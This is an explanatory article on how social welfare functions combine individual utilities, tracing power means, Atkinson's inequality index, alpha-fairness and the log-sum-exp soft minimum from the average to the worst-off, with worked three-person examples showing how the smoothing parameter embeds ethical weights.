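# Smoothing parameters in welfare aggregation: the ethical choice between the average and the worst-off

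## Combining many people's welfare into one score

In welfare economics, a social welfare function is a rule that combines numbers representing how well off each person is into a single score for ranking options. Economists use these rules to compare taxes, health programmes and other policies that help some people and hurt others. Machine learning researchers use them to train or choose systems whose errors affect some people more than others. One simple rule takes the average of the numbers, and another uses only the smallest. Many formulas lie between the two and contain an adjustable number, the aggregation parameter, which moves the score from the average towards the minimum. This parameter determines how large a gain to some people must be to outweigh a loss to others, though engineers often treat it as a technical setting.

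### Utilities and the rules that combine them

The score combines utilities, which are numbers that measure how well off each person is under each option, with higher numbers being better. *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (Van Tassel, 2024) relays a summary by Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, of how this works for government policy. The analyst converts each possible outcome into a list of well-being numbers, one per member of the population, and then ranks the lists. The numbers have to be comparable between people, so that a 5 for one person means the same level of well-being as a 5 for another. This is a strong assumption, but without it nobody could say who is worst off. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (Rigobon, 2023) makes this assumption by treating the error in a model's prediction about a person as the harm to that person,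 on the same scale for everyone, and leaves the choice of a better measure to each application.

Suppose that three people face three options with these utilities:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Utilitarian aggregation ranks options by the sum or the average of utilities, which give the same ranking when the number of people is fixed. It ranks A first, then B, then C. Maximin ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person, which reverses that order. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. If Person 3 rose to 9 in option C while the others stayed at 6, the maximin score would not change, but leximin would rank the new option above the original.

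Each of the simple rules has an obvious drawback. Utilitarian aggregation counts a point of utility the same whoever receives it, so, as Rigobon observes, a tiny rise in the average can justify a large rise in inequality. Under maximin, no gain to Persons 2 and 3 in option A could make up for even the smallest further loss to Person 1.

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian transforms each person's utility with a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, and then adds up the results. *Prioritarianism in Practice* describes the view as covering the whole range from utilitarianism, which gives the worse off no priority, to leximin, which gives them absolute priority. The more sharply the function bends, the greater the priority, and in many formulas the aggregation parameter controls the bend.

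Moving from option A to option B gives Person 1 three points and takes three from each of the others, so the others together lose two points for every point Person 1 gains. Moving from B to C gives Person 1 one more point and takes four from the others. With an intermediate setting of the parameter, the combined score can rise from A to B and fall from B to C, which ranks B first.

### The Pigou–Dalton principle

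Economists who measure inequality widely accept the Pigou–Dalton principle as a constraint on such rules. It says that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off person should not lower the score, provided that it preserves their order and the total. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, states it exactly. If person h holds more of some good than person l (g_h > g_l), moving an amount Δ > 0 from h to l improves the distribution, provided that g_h − Δ ≥ g_l + Δ and nobody else's holding changes. Adler calls such a transfer "non-leaky" because the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses.

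Adler's version is stricter because it requires the transfer to make the outcome better, not just no worse. Moving one point from Person 3 to Person 2 in option A gives (2, 11, 11), which leaves the average at 8 and the minimum at 2. Utilitarian aggregation and maximin, the two ends of the range, therefore satisfy the weak form of the principle but fail Adler's. Leximin satisfies both, because the second-lowest utility rises from 10 to 11.

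The principle began as a claim about income. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou argued that moving income from a relatively rich man to a relatively poor man "of similar temperament" must raise total satisfaction, since it satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, cited an earlier book by Pigou and turned the idea into a test for measures of inequality. A transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality if it is smaller than the gap between their incomes, and reduces it most when it is half that gap. Dalton used the test to reject the mean deviation, a common measure of spread, because it would not change if people just above the average were taxed to pay for "additional comforts for millionaires".

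Pigou and Dalton both relied on the falling value of extra income, so a utilitarian can accept everything they said. Applying the principle to well-being itself needs a different justification, because utilities already reflect the falling value of income. Adler appeals to fairness between claims. In his view, each person has a claim to the distribution that makes them better off, and a just distribution accommodates conflicting claims fairly. He also restricts the principle to cases in which the worse-off person is not responsible for being worse off. A formula that uses only a list of utilities cannot apply this restriction, because the list contains no information about responsibility.

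Even if we grant all this, the principle does not rank A, B and C, because their totals are 24, 21 and 18, and every step from A towards C loses utility. Dalton called the scope of his test "narrowly limited", because it covers only some comparisons in which the total and the number of people stay constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes the principle as "quite weak", since it concerns only transfers that lose no utility. The principle excludes rules that reward inequality, but it does not determine how much utility a transfer may lose and still be worthwhile. In the formulas between the average and the minimum, the aggregation parameter sets that limit.

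### Maximin and Rawls

Maximin is often called "Rawlsian", after the American philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his work helped get economists who study redistribution to consider maximin as well as the sum of utilities, but they took longer to realise that his principle does not apply to utilities.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, puts equal basic liberties first, including the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. No economic gain can justify infringing them. Social and economic inequalities must be attached to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and they must work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement, called the difference principle, is the part of the theory that resembles maximin. Fair opportunity also takes priority over it under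 the rules reproduced in Pomona College's *The Argument for Rawls’s Principles*.

The difference principle also has a different subject. It concerns primary goods, which Rawls defines as things every rational person presumably wants, and in particular income, wealth and positions of authority. It applies to a society's basic institutions and compares the prospects of representative people in different social positions, such as unskilled workers and entrepreneurs. Entrepreneurs may have better prospects than workers only if lowering those prospects would leave workers even worse off. Rawls expressly excludes cases where someone divides goods among needy people he knows, and warns that intuitions about such cases may be a poor guide to designing institutions. A formula that scores options for a list of particular individuals is much closer to these excluded cases.

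Rawls also expected the interests of the average and the worst-off to conflict less than they do in the three options. He thought that in a reasonably just society, a change that helps the lowest position will often help those in the middle too, and that in such cases the difference principle and average utility have similar practical consequences. But in the move from A to B to C, each gain to Person 1 comes with losses to both of the others. Rawls stated a "lexical" version of his principle for ties, which has the structure of leximin, but he doubted that actual cases would call for it. Boyer (2024) argues that maximin, leximin and the genuine difference principle are distinct.

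The name "maximin" bothered Rawls because economists already used it for the rule of picking, under great uncertainty, the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He worried that readers would think his theory depended on an extreme aversion to risk, which is roughly how Harsanyi (1975) read it in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*. Rawls (1974) did use the word for his own principle in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, but insisted that the criterion of equity and the rule for uncertainty were "two very different things".

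Rawls later accepted that the rule for uncertainty could not justify the difference principle on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains why. Some rival theories protect the basic liberties, guarantee a decent social minimum and then maximise average utility. Someone at the bottom of such a society could tolerate the result, so a cautious chooser has no disaster to avoid. These theories also compromise between the average and the worst-off, but they use a floor instead of a sliding parameter. Rawls replied mainly by appealing to reciprocity, because above the floor the better off could still gain at the expense of the worse off.

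A formula that takes the smallest number in a list captures very little of this. Rigobon, who uses the label, says that his account of Rawls is "greatly simplified" and assumes that liberties and fair opportunity are already in place, though he concedes that actual societies may lack them. Maximin over individual utilities may still be the right rule for some purpose, but its defenders cannot simply borrow Rawls's arguments.

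### Why engineers smooth the minimum

Much engineering software, including the software that trains machine-learning models, improves a design in small steps. At each step it computes a gradient, which records how much the score would change if each adjustable quantity changed slightly, and then adjusts the quantities to raise the score. The minimum works poorly with this method. In option A, a slight change in Person 1's utility changes the minimum by the same amount, while a slight change for Person 2 or Person 3 has no effect. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022), a study of fairness in the labour market, describes the general pattern, in which the gradient is 1 at a unique minimum and 0 everywhere else. Option C has a different problem because all three people tie at 6. Raising one person's utility leaves the minimum unchanged, but lowering it reduces the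 minimum, so the function has a corner at that point and no single slope describes it.

*Differentiable Satellite Constellation Configuration via Relaxed Coverage and Revisit Objectives* (2026) shows a practical problem with optimizing the worst case, though its subject is satellites rather than welfare. The task is to choose orbits that shorten the longest gap between passes over points on the ground. That gap has zero gradients almost everywhere, so they don't show the software how to adjust the orbits.

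When the terms represent people, giving zero weight to everyone but the worst-off is also a moral problem. Rigobon considers a model trained to minimize its largest error for any individual. If one person is uniquely hard to predict, then once the model has done the best it can for that person, the objective doesn't reward better predictions for anyone else.

The usual remedy is to replace the minimum with a smooth function that stays close to it. Candidates include the soft minimum, which combines exponentials of the utilities and takes a logarithm, and the power mean, which averages the utilities after raising them to a chosen exponent. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026) shows that the soft minimum's gradient is a weighted mix of all the terms, with the largest weights on the lowest. This removes the corner and gives everyone some weight, but how much each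 person counts depends on a parameter that the plain minimum did not have.

Engineers generally judge this parameter by how closely the smooth function approximates the original. The satellite study sets it to 10 minutes and bounds the resulting error. *Delay and Throughput Analysis of Computation Offloading in Mobile Edge Computing* (2026), which smooths the longest of several computing delays, calls for a value that keeps the approximation accurate and the gradients numerically stable. These standards make sense when the designer wants the worst case and regards any departure from it as error.

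They are less adequate when the terms belong to different people, because the parameter then sets the welfare weights, which determine how much a small gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another. *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (2021) comes close to this case. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and the paper's method aims to reduce the loss of the worst-served participant. It smooths the maximum loss and shrinks the parameter each time the algorithm approaches convergence. If training runs long enough, the objective ends up close to the pure worst case. If training stops early, the participants' weights depend on how far the parameter has shrunk. The method therefore sets the weights through the progress of the computation, without requiring anyone to decide how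 much the other participants should give up for the worst-served one.

Rigobon treats the same kind of parameter as an ethical choice. Changing it moves his formula from the utilitarian objective to the worst case, and he proposes setting it according to the designer's preferences between the two. In his experiments, more complex models could improve both measures at once, so some apparent conflicts come from a poor set of options and disappear with a better model. Where the options are fixed, as with A, B and C, someone has to choose, and the designer's preferences may differ from those of the people affected.

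Such a choice is hidden when someone leaves the parameter at a default value, or tunes it for another purpose such as numerical stability, without telling the people affected. They see which option won, but not that another setting would have changed the winner.

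## Power means: one exponent from the average to the minimum

The power mean is a formula whose exponent, p, moves the score from the average to the minimum. For n people with utilities u₁ to u_n, it raises each utility to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p:

M_p = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + u_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The last step reverses the first, so the score is on the same scale as the utilities and always lies between the lowest and the highest. If everyone has a utility of 6, the score is 6 for every p.

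At p = 1 the powers change nothing and the score is the average. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it would divide 1 by 0, but as p approaches 0 the score approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the utilities. At p = −1 the score is the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of the reciprocals. As p falls towards minus infinity, the term for the smallest utility dominates the others and the score approaches the minimum. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proves that the score never rises when p falls, and notes that only this family satisfies a short list of axioms. Exponents above 1 move the score towards the utility of the best-off person, so a welfare function that gives any priority to the worse off needs p below 1.

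For option A, where the three people have 2, 10 and 12, the geometric mean is the cube root of 240, or 6.21. The scores at other exponents are as follows:

| p | A (2, 10, 12) | B (5, 7, 9) | C (6, 6, 6) | Top option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 | A |
| 0.4 | 7.00 | 6.88 | 6.00 | A |
| 0.3 | 6.81 | 6.86 | 6.00 | B |
| 0 | 6.21 | 6.80 | 6.00 | B |
| −1 | 4.39 | 6.61 | 6.00 | B |
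| −4 | 2.63 | 6.10 | 6.00 | B |
| −5 | 2.49 | 5.97 | 6.00 | C |
| −∞ | 2.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | C |

Unlike the minimum, a power mean with any finite exponent also rises when people who are not the worst off gain. For any two options, a sufficiently negative p gives the same ranking as leximin, even though the power mean's value approaches the minimum as p falls.

### Welfare weights and the leaky bucket

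The exponent's ethical content lies in the welfare weights. If person i's utility rises slightly, the score rises at the rate

∂M_p/∂u_i = (1/n) · u_i^(p−1) · M_p^(1−p)

Only the middle factor differs between people, so the others cancel when we divide person i's weight by person j's:

weight of i / weight of j = (u_j / u_i)^(1−p)

In option A, Person 3 has six times the utility of Person 1. A small gain in utility for Person 1 counts the same as an equal gain for Person 3 at p = 1, 6 times as much at p = 0, 36 times as much at p = −1, and 46,656 times as much at p = −5.

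These ratios are easier to judge as losses in a transfer. Suppose that j gives up one unit and a fraction b disappears on the way, so that i receives 1 − b. A small transfer of this kind raises the score as long as

b < 1 − (u_i / u_j)^(1−p)

The economist Arthur Okun made this question famous in 1975 with his leaky bucket. In the passage reproduced in The Incidental Economist's *Okun’s leaky-bucket experiment*, he compares the top 5 percent of American families, whose after-tax incomes averaged about $45,000, with the bottom 20 percent, who averaged about $5,000. A tax of $4,000 on each affluent family could in principle pay for a grant of $1,000 to each poor one, because there are four times as many poor families. But the money is carried in a leaky bucket, where the leak stands for administrative costs and the weaker incentives that taxes and grants create. Okun asks readers how much leakage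 they would accept before abandoning the plan. His own limit was 60 percent, but he tells readers that their answer "cannot be right or wrong".

Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, convert that answer into a value for inequality aversion, ε, which equals 1 − p. The rich families have nine times the income of the poor ones, so a 60 percent limit means that 9^ε = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. That gives ε of about 0.42, or p of about 0.58. This calculation is exact only for very small transfers, and for Okun's full $4,000 tax they get an ε of 0.43.

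The difference grows with the size of the transfer, because each dollar moved narrows the income gap that justified moving it. If a transfer with the same 60 percent leak equalises the incomes of one rich family and one poor one, the rich family gives up $28,571, and the whole transfer is worthwhile only if ε is at least about 0.85. Someone may therefore accept a 60 percent leak on a small tax and reject it on a large one without being inconsistent.

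The acceptable leak also depends on how far apart the two incomes are. According to Gaspar and colleagues' figures, an observer with ε = 0.5 would accept a loss of up to 29 percent when one household has twice the other's income, and up to 68 percent when it has ten times as much. With ε = 2, the limits are 75 and 99 percent. An exponent that looks moderate when incomes are close can therefore imply an extreme view when they are far apart. Surveys have since put versions of Okun's question to the public.

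Okun asked about money, but the same arithmetic applies to utilities. Half of what Persons 2 and 3 give up is lost in the move from A to B, and three quarters in the move from B to C. The first small step from A towards B is worthwhile at any p below about 0.59. The whole move to B is worthwhile only if p is below about 0.33, because by the end Person 1 is much closer to the others.

### An uneven dial

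A switching value is the exponent at which the top-ranked option changes. Solving numerically for equal scores gives p ≈ 0.33 for A and B, and p ≈ −4.74 for B and C. In terms of ε, the switching values are about 0.67 and 5.74.

Equal steps in p therefore have very unequal effects. Lowering p from 0.4 to 0.3 changes the winner from A to B, and B then keeps winning down to −4.7. Below that, C wins for every p down to minus infinity. A designer who tried −1, −2, −3 and −4 would get B every time and might conclude that the exponent hardly matters, although A would have won at 0.4, which is only slightly closer to the average.

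B stays first throughout the long middle stretch, but C overtakes A for second place near p = −0.11, which matters if B later becomes unavailable. These switching values apply only to these three options. Another set would have different values, or none if one option gave everybody more than any other option did.

How close the score for a given exponent comes to the minimum also depends on the size of the group. Suppose one person has a utility of 1 and everyone else has 10. With p = −10 and a group of three, the score is 1.12, very close to the minimum. In a group of a million it is 3.98, because the formula averages the worst-off person's large term over a million people. That person's weight relative to any other individual is 10^11 to 1 in both groups, but the larger group has far more people who can together outweigh them. Someone who chose p = −10 because it was almost equivalent to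 maximin in a small test group could find that it behaves quite differently for a whole country.

### Why the zero point matters

Multiplying every utility by 10 multiplies every power mean by 10 and so preserves the ranking, but adding 10 to every utility can change the ranking. At p = 0, option B has a higher power mean than A, 6.80 to 6.21. After the addition, the utilities are 12, 20 and 22 in A and 15, 17 and 19 in B, and A has the higher power mean, 17.41 to 16.92.

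Each person's gains and losses between the options are the same as before, but the ratios between people's utilities have changed. Person 3 had six times Person 1's utility in option A and now has only 1.83 times as much, so at p = 0 the weight on Person 1 relative to Person 3 falls from 6 to 1.83. The switching value between A and B drops from 0.33 to about −0.89, and the one between B and C drops from −4.74 to about −14.1. Adding 10 to everyone's utility raises both the average and the minimum by 10 in every option, so their rankings stay the same, while rankings by the power means between them depend on where zero is set.

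An exponent fully describes someone's values only when it comes with a definition of zero. Income has an obvious zero, but a well-being score built from a questionnaire may not. Two analysts who agree on p = 0 could still rank the options differently because one uses a scale that starts at 0 and the other uses one that starts at 10.

The focus on ratios is open to dispute even for income. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, suspect that most people would accept that inequality stays the same when all incomes grow by the same percentage, but that a substantial minority might not. Dalton, for one, thought that equal percentage increases make inequality worse and that giving everyone the same sum reduces it.

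Zero and negative utilities cause more serious trouble. Pardeshi and colleagues define the power mean only for positive utilities. If one person has zero utility, the score at p = 0 is zero because the utilities are multiplied together. At negative exponents, the score tends to zero as that person's utility does. Two options that each leave one person at zero therefore tie, however well everyone else does. With p between 0 and 1, the score can still rank such options, but the welfare weight u^(p−1) becomes infinite at zero, so the first tiny gain to that person justifies almost any rate of loss to others.

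With negative utilities, the power mean is not a real number for many exponents, and for others it can rise when people become worse off. For example, with p = −1, utilities of −1, 10 and 12 give a score of −3.67. Reducing the two higher utilities to 1 each raises the score to 3, although this makes two people worse off and nobody better off.

A common fix is to add a small constant before applying the powers, but this moves the zero point and so changes the weights. If one person has 0 and another has 10, adding 0.01 to both makes the first person's weight 1,001 times the second's at p = 0. Adding 1 instead makes it 11 times, and a programmer might choose either constant just to prevent a software crash.

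Many systems instead record losses, such as errors, delays or costs, where higher numbers are worse. A lower score is then better, and the useful exponents are 1 and above. At p = 1 the score is the average loss, and as p rises towards infinity it approaches the largest loss. A small reduction in person i's loss counts in proportion to that loss raised to the power p − 1, so with p = 2 it counts twice as much for someone who loses 4 as for someone who loses 2.

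When applied to losses, exponents below 1 would do the opposite of what the designer intends. Suppose a total loss of 4 has to fall on two people and the rule minimises the sum of the square roots of their losses (p = 0.5). The sum is 2.83 if they split the loss equally and 2 if one person bears all of it, so the rule selects the unequal split. An engineer who copies p = 0.5 from a formula for utilities into one for losses will get a system that concentrates harm on individuals instead of spreading it.

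Subtracting each loss from some maximum would turn losses back into utilities, but the choice of maximum would then set the zero point.

### Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent

Although the power mean works for any positive utilities, economists know it mainly from the measurement of income inequality. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, based his measure on the equally distributed equivalent. This is the level of income which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. The British economist's inequality index is the shortfall of that level from the mean:

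index = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent / mean)

With the function he chose, the equivalent is the power mean of the incomes with exponent p = 1 − ε. Gaspar and colleagues work through a case with two families, one on $45,000 and one on $5,000, so the mean income is $25,000. With ε = 0.5 the equivalent is $20,000 and the index is 0.2, which means an observer with that ε would give up as much as a fifth of total income to make the two equal. With ε = 2 the equivalent falls to $9,000 and the index rises to 0.64.

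The scores for A, B and C have the same meaning. At p = 0, option A is as good as giving everyone 6.21, even though its average is 8, so its index is 0.22. Option B has a lower average but ranks higher because its index is only 0.03. The score always equals the mean multiplied by one minus the index, so it separates the average level from the fraction lost to inequality at a given ε.

Dalton had already proposed measuring inequality by the share of potential welfare it destroys. Schwartz and Winship explain that his measure needs more information than anyone is likely to have. If welfare equals a + b log(income), Dalton's measure depends on the ratio of a to b, although neither constant affects how transfers compare. Atkinson avoided the problem by measuring the loss in units of income rather than welfare.

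Atkinson also wanted the index to stay the same when all incomes rise or fall in proportion, as Rolf Aaberge explains in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* (Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2017). For a score that adds up a function of each person's income, only the power function meets this requirement, with the logarithm at ε = 1. Atkinson applied the function directly to incomes, whereas Dalton had added up utilities. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own paper.

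Atkinson found that the ranking of countries by inequality depended heavily on ε. This can happen when the countries' Lorenz curves cross. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 percent, the poorest 20 percent and so on. If one country's curve lies above another's throughout, that country ranks as more equal for every positive ε. Schwartz and Winship found that the curves crossed in 50 of the 66 possible pairs in data for twelve countries from around 1950.

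India and the United States were one such pair. The poorest fifth received 7.8 percent of income in India and 4.8 percent in the United States, but the richest twentieth received 33.5 percent in India and 20.4 percent in the United States. With ε = 0.5, Atkinson's index was 0.19 for India and 0.13 for the United States, making India more unequal. With ε = 2, which gives more weight to the poorest, the figures were 0.40 and 0.42, making the United States more unequal. The two countries tied at an ε of about 1.75. Which country counts as more unequal therefore depends on how much weight the bottom gets relative to the top.

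Which of two countries has the higher equally distributed equivalent income can also depend on ε. Gaspar and colleagues calculated these equivalents for 139 countries in 2015. Mean income per person in their household surveys, adjusted for prices, was $24,128 in the United States and $18,495 in Sweden. With ε = 0.5 the United States still led, by $20,880 to $17,470. With ε = 1.5 Sweden led by $15,478 to $14,404, and with ε = 2 by $14,102 to $7,985. The American figure fell by almost half between ε = 1.5 and ε = 2. At ε = 2 the equivalent is a harmonic mean, which a few incomes close to zero can lower greatly. Results at high ε therefore depend on how accurately surveys record the poorest households.

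The answer changes with ε, but Atkinson argued that a measure without such a parameter also depends on an ethical judgement. As Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018) put it in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, there is no purely "statistical" index of inequality, because every index gives more weight to some part of the distribution. Atkinson's parameter lets readers see and change that weighting.

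Schwartz and Winship's results support him. In their data, the standard deviation of the logarithm of income, a common measure with no adjustable parameter, ranked the twelve countries exactly as Atkinson's index does with ε between 1.81 and 1.84. The Gini coefficient, which newspapers and statistical offices quote most, came close to the index's rankings for ε between 0.55 and 0.95. A researcher who switched from one measure to the other would have changed the implied aversion to inequality without stating a value for it. These matches hold only for that set of countries, since the Gini coefficient has a different structure. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, describes it as a welfare function that weights people by rank, from 1 for the largest income to the number of people for the smallest.

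That difference in structure also limits the value judgements ε can make explicit. Changing ε adjusts a judgement in which only ratios between incomes matter, so it cannot express a concern with rank or absolute gaps. Creedy points out that some people would object to a transfer from the richest person to the second richest being called an improvement, because it leaves the top two further above everyone else, yet every positive ε counts it as an improvement. Creedy also credits Atkinson's 1970 paper with using the leaky-bucket test to help readers choose a value of ε, five years before Okun's book. With ε = 1, for example, taking a dollar from someone with twice the recipient's income is worthwhile if more than 50 cents reaches the recipient.

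### Converting between p, ε and alpha

Network engineers arrived at the same family while working out how to divide limited capacity among computers sending data over shared links. In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) choose the rates x that maximise the sum of x^(1−α)/(1−α), or of log x when α = 1. This rule, called alpha-fairness, ranks allocations exactly as a power mean with p = 1 − α does, so α and ε are the same number. Setting α = 1 gives "proportional fairness", under which switching to any other feasible allocation would cause total percentage losses at least as large as the total percentage gains. As α grows, the rates approach "max-min fairness", under which nobody's rate can rise without lowering the rate of someone whose rate is no higher.

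If all the connections share a single link, every positive α divides it equally. The parameter matters when some users need more capacity to serve than others. In one of Mo and Walrand's examples, User 1's data cross two links, while User 2 uses only the first link and User 3 only the second. If each link has a capacity of 1, both of the others lose whatever User 1 gets, and the optimal rate for User 1 is 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)). This rate is 0.20 at α = 0.5, 0.33 at α = 1 and 0.41 at α = 2, and it approaches 0.50 as α goes to infinity. The total rate falls from 1.80 at α = 0.5 towards 1.50, so the engineer has to decide whether a higher rate for User 1 justifies a lower total.

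Economists also call these functions constant-elasticity functions. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly the best allocation responds to an increase in the resources needed to help one person. It equals 1/(1 − p), or 1/ε. Serving User 1 takes twice as many resources as serving either of the others, so the best allocation gives each of the others 2^σ times User 1's rate. When σ is high, people who take more resources to help receive much smaller shares. As σ approaches 0, the resources needed to help someone stop affecting their share.

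| Rule | p | ε or α | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (utilitarian) | 1 | 0 | ∞ |
| Square-root mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Geometric mean, proportional fairness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | −∞ | ∞ | 0 |

The conventions are easy to mix up because they run in opposite directions. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, writes Atkinson's index with the exponent, so a lower number means more aversion to inequality. Most other economists use ε, which rises with aversion. An ε of 2 is the same as an exponent of −1. Mo and Walrand add to the confusion by using p for the weights they attach to individual connections.

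Converting between parameters also requires that both apply to the same quantity. With α = 2, Mo and Walrand's rule minimises the sum of 1/x, where x is a user's transmission speed. If all users send files of the same size, 1/x is proportional to each user's waiting time, so the rule minimises average waiting time. It is therefore utilitarian if losses are measured by waiting time, but strongly averse to inequality, with p = −1, if welfare is measured by speed.

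A technical fix can easily alter the weights, as it did in Mo and Walrand's own algorithm. For α above 1, one term in a connection's control signal becomes very large when the connection's rate x is below 1, which makes the system unstable. They therefore replaced x with x + 1 in that term. With α = 3, the original rule gives a connection with a rate of 0.1 a weight 1,000 times that of a connection with a rate of 1. After the change, the ratio is about 33. The algorithm still approaches max-min fairness as α grows, but at α = 3 the slower connection has lost most of its priority.

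## Log-sum-exp: a soft minimum whose parameter depends on the units

The soft minimum also moves from the average to the minimum, but it uses exponentials where the power mean uses powers. For n people with utilities u₁ to u_n and a parameter λ above zero, the score is

S_λ = −(1/λ) ln[(exp(−λu₁) + … + exp(−λu_n)) / n]

The term exp(−λu) shrinks quickly as u rises, so low utilities dominate the average inside the brackets. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −λ then returns the result to the scale of the utilities, so if everyone has a utility of 6, the score is 6 for every λ.

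A short argument shows how close the score comes to the minimum. Let m be the lowest utility. One of the n exponential terms equals exp(−λm) and none exceeds it, so their average lies between exp(−λm)/n and exp(−λm). Taking logarithms and dividing by −λ gives

m ≤ S_λ ≤ m + (ln n)/λ

As λ grows, the upper limit falls to m, so the score approaches the minimum. When λ is small, exp(−λu) is approximately 1 − λu. The average in the brackets is then about 1 − λ × mean and its logarithm is about −λ × mean, so the score approaches the mean.

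The three options score as follows:

| λ | A (2, 10, 12) | B (5, 7, 9) | C (6, 6, 6) | Top option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 8.00 | 7.00 | 6.00 | A |
| 0.05 | 7.52 | 6.93 | 6.00 | A |
| 0.1 | 7.01 | 6.87 | 6.00 | A |
| 0.2 | 6.04 | 6.74 | 6.00 | B |
| 0.5 | 4.15 | 6.38 | 6.00 | B |
| 1 | 3.10 | 5.96 | 6.00 | C |
| 5 | 2.22 | 5.22 | 6.00 | C |
| ∞ (limit) | 2.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | C |

Solving for equal scores puts the switching values at λ ≈ 0.117 for A and B, and λ ≈ 0.935 for B and C.

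As with power means, how close the score comes to the minimum depends on the size of the group. The score can exceed the minimum by at most (ln n)/λ, which at λ = 1 is 1.1 points for a group of three and 13.8 points for a group of a million. If one person has a utility of 1 and everyone else has 10, the score at λ = 1 is 2.10 for the group of three and 9.99 for the group of a million.

For losses, the mirror image of the formula is

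L_λ = (1/λ) ln[(exp(λℓ₁) + … + exp(λℓ_n)) / n]

This score moves from the average loss to the largest loss as λ grows. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies it to the distances residents travel to a service. Planners can adjust λ to move between minimizing the average distance and minimizing the longest, two standard goals in choosing sites.

### Weights that depend on gaps

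The derivative of the score gives the welfare weights:

∂S_λ/∂u_i = exp(−λu_i) / (exp(−λu₁) + … + exp(−λu_n))

The weights add up to 1. If person j is d units better off than person i, dividing one weight by the other gives

weight of i / weight of j = exp(λd)

In option A, Person 1 is 10 points below Person 3, so a small gain to Person 1 counts 2.7 times as much as the same gain to Person 3 at λ = 0.1, 148 times as much at λ = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as much at λ = 1. In terms of Okun's bucket, the largest acceptable leak in a small transfer across a gap of d points is 1 − exp(−λd), or 63 percent for these two people at λ = 0.1.

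The weight doubles each time the gap grows by (ln 2)/λ, which is 6.9 points at λ = 0.1. This "doubling gap" is easier to judge than λ itself, because it is an amount of utility.

The relative weights of two people depend only on the gap between their utilities, so people with 2 and 12 get the same relative weights as people with 102 and 112. The geometric mean would give the worse-off person 6 times the weight of the better-off person in the first pair, but only 1.1 times in the second. The soft minimum also accepts zero and negative utilities, which cause problems for power means. Adding 10 to everyone's utility adds 10 to the score of every option, so the ranking doesn't change. Programmers often subtract the lowest utility from everyone's to stop the exponentials from overflowing, then add it back to the score, which doesn't affect the weights.

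When λ is small, a second-order expansion of the exponential gives a simpler formula:

S_λ ≈ mean − (λ/2) × variance

The variances of A, B and C are 18.67, 2.67 and 0. At λ = 0.05 the approximation gives 7.53 for A and 6.93 for B, close to the exact 7.52 and 6.93. It puts the switch from A to B at λ = 0.125, slightly too high, and the switch from B to C at λ = 0.75, well below the true value.

At λ = 1, the approximation gives option A a score of −1.33, although nobody in A has less than 2. The variance penalty also counts distance above the mean, so when λ is above 0.25, the approximate score for A falls if Person 3 gains and nobody loses. The exact soft minimum never falls in such a case. A designer who replaces the soft minimum with a mean and a variance penalty should therefore check that λ is small relative to the spread of utilities.

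### Why the units matter

Suppose an analyst multiplies every utility by 10, so that option A becomes (20, 100, 120), and keeps λ = 0.05. The scores are now 41.5 for A, 63.8 for B and 60 for C. B wins, although A won on the old scale. Nobody's situation has changed, but every gap in utility is 10 times as large, so the weight of Person 1 relative to Person 3 has risen from 1.65 to 148.

The exponent λu has to be a pure number, so λ has units of "per unit of utility". If all utilities are multiplied by 10, λ has to be divided by 10 to preserve the ranking. *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups* (Sheriff and Maguire, 2013) gives the example of an outcome measured in pounds with a parameter of 0.5. An analyst who converts the outcome to kilograms divides it by 2.2, and so has to multiply the parameter by 2.2, which makes it 1.1. If the analyst converts the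 outcome but leaves the parameter at 0.5, the ranking can reverse.

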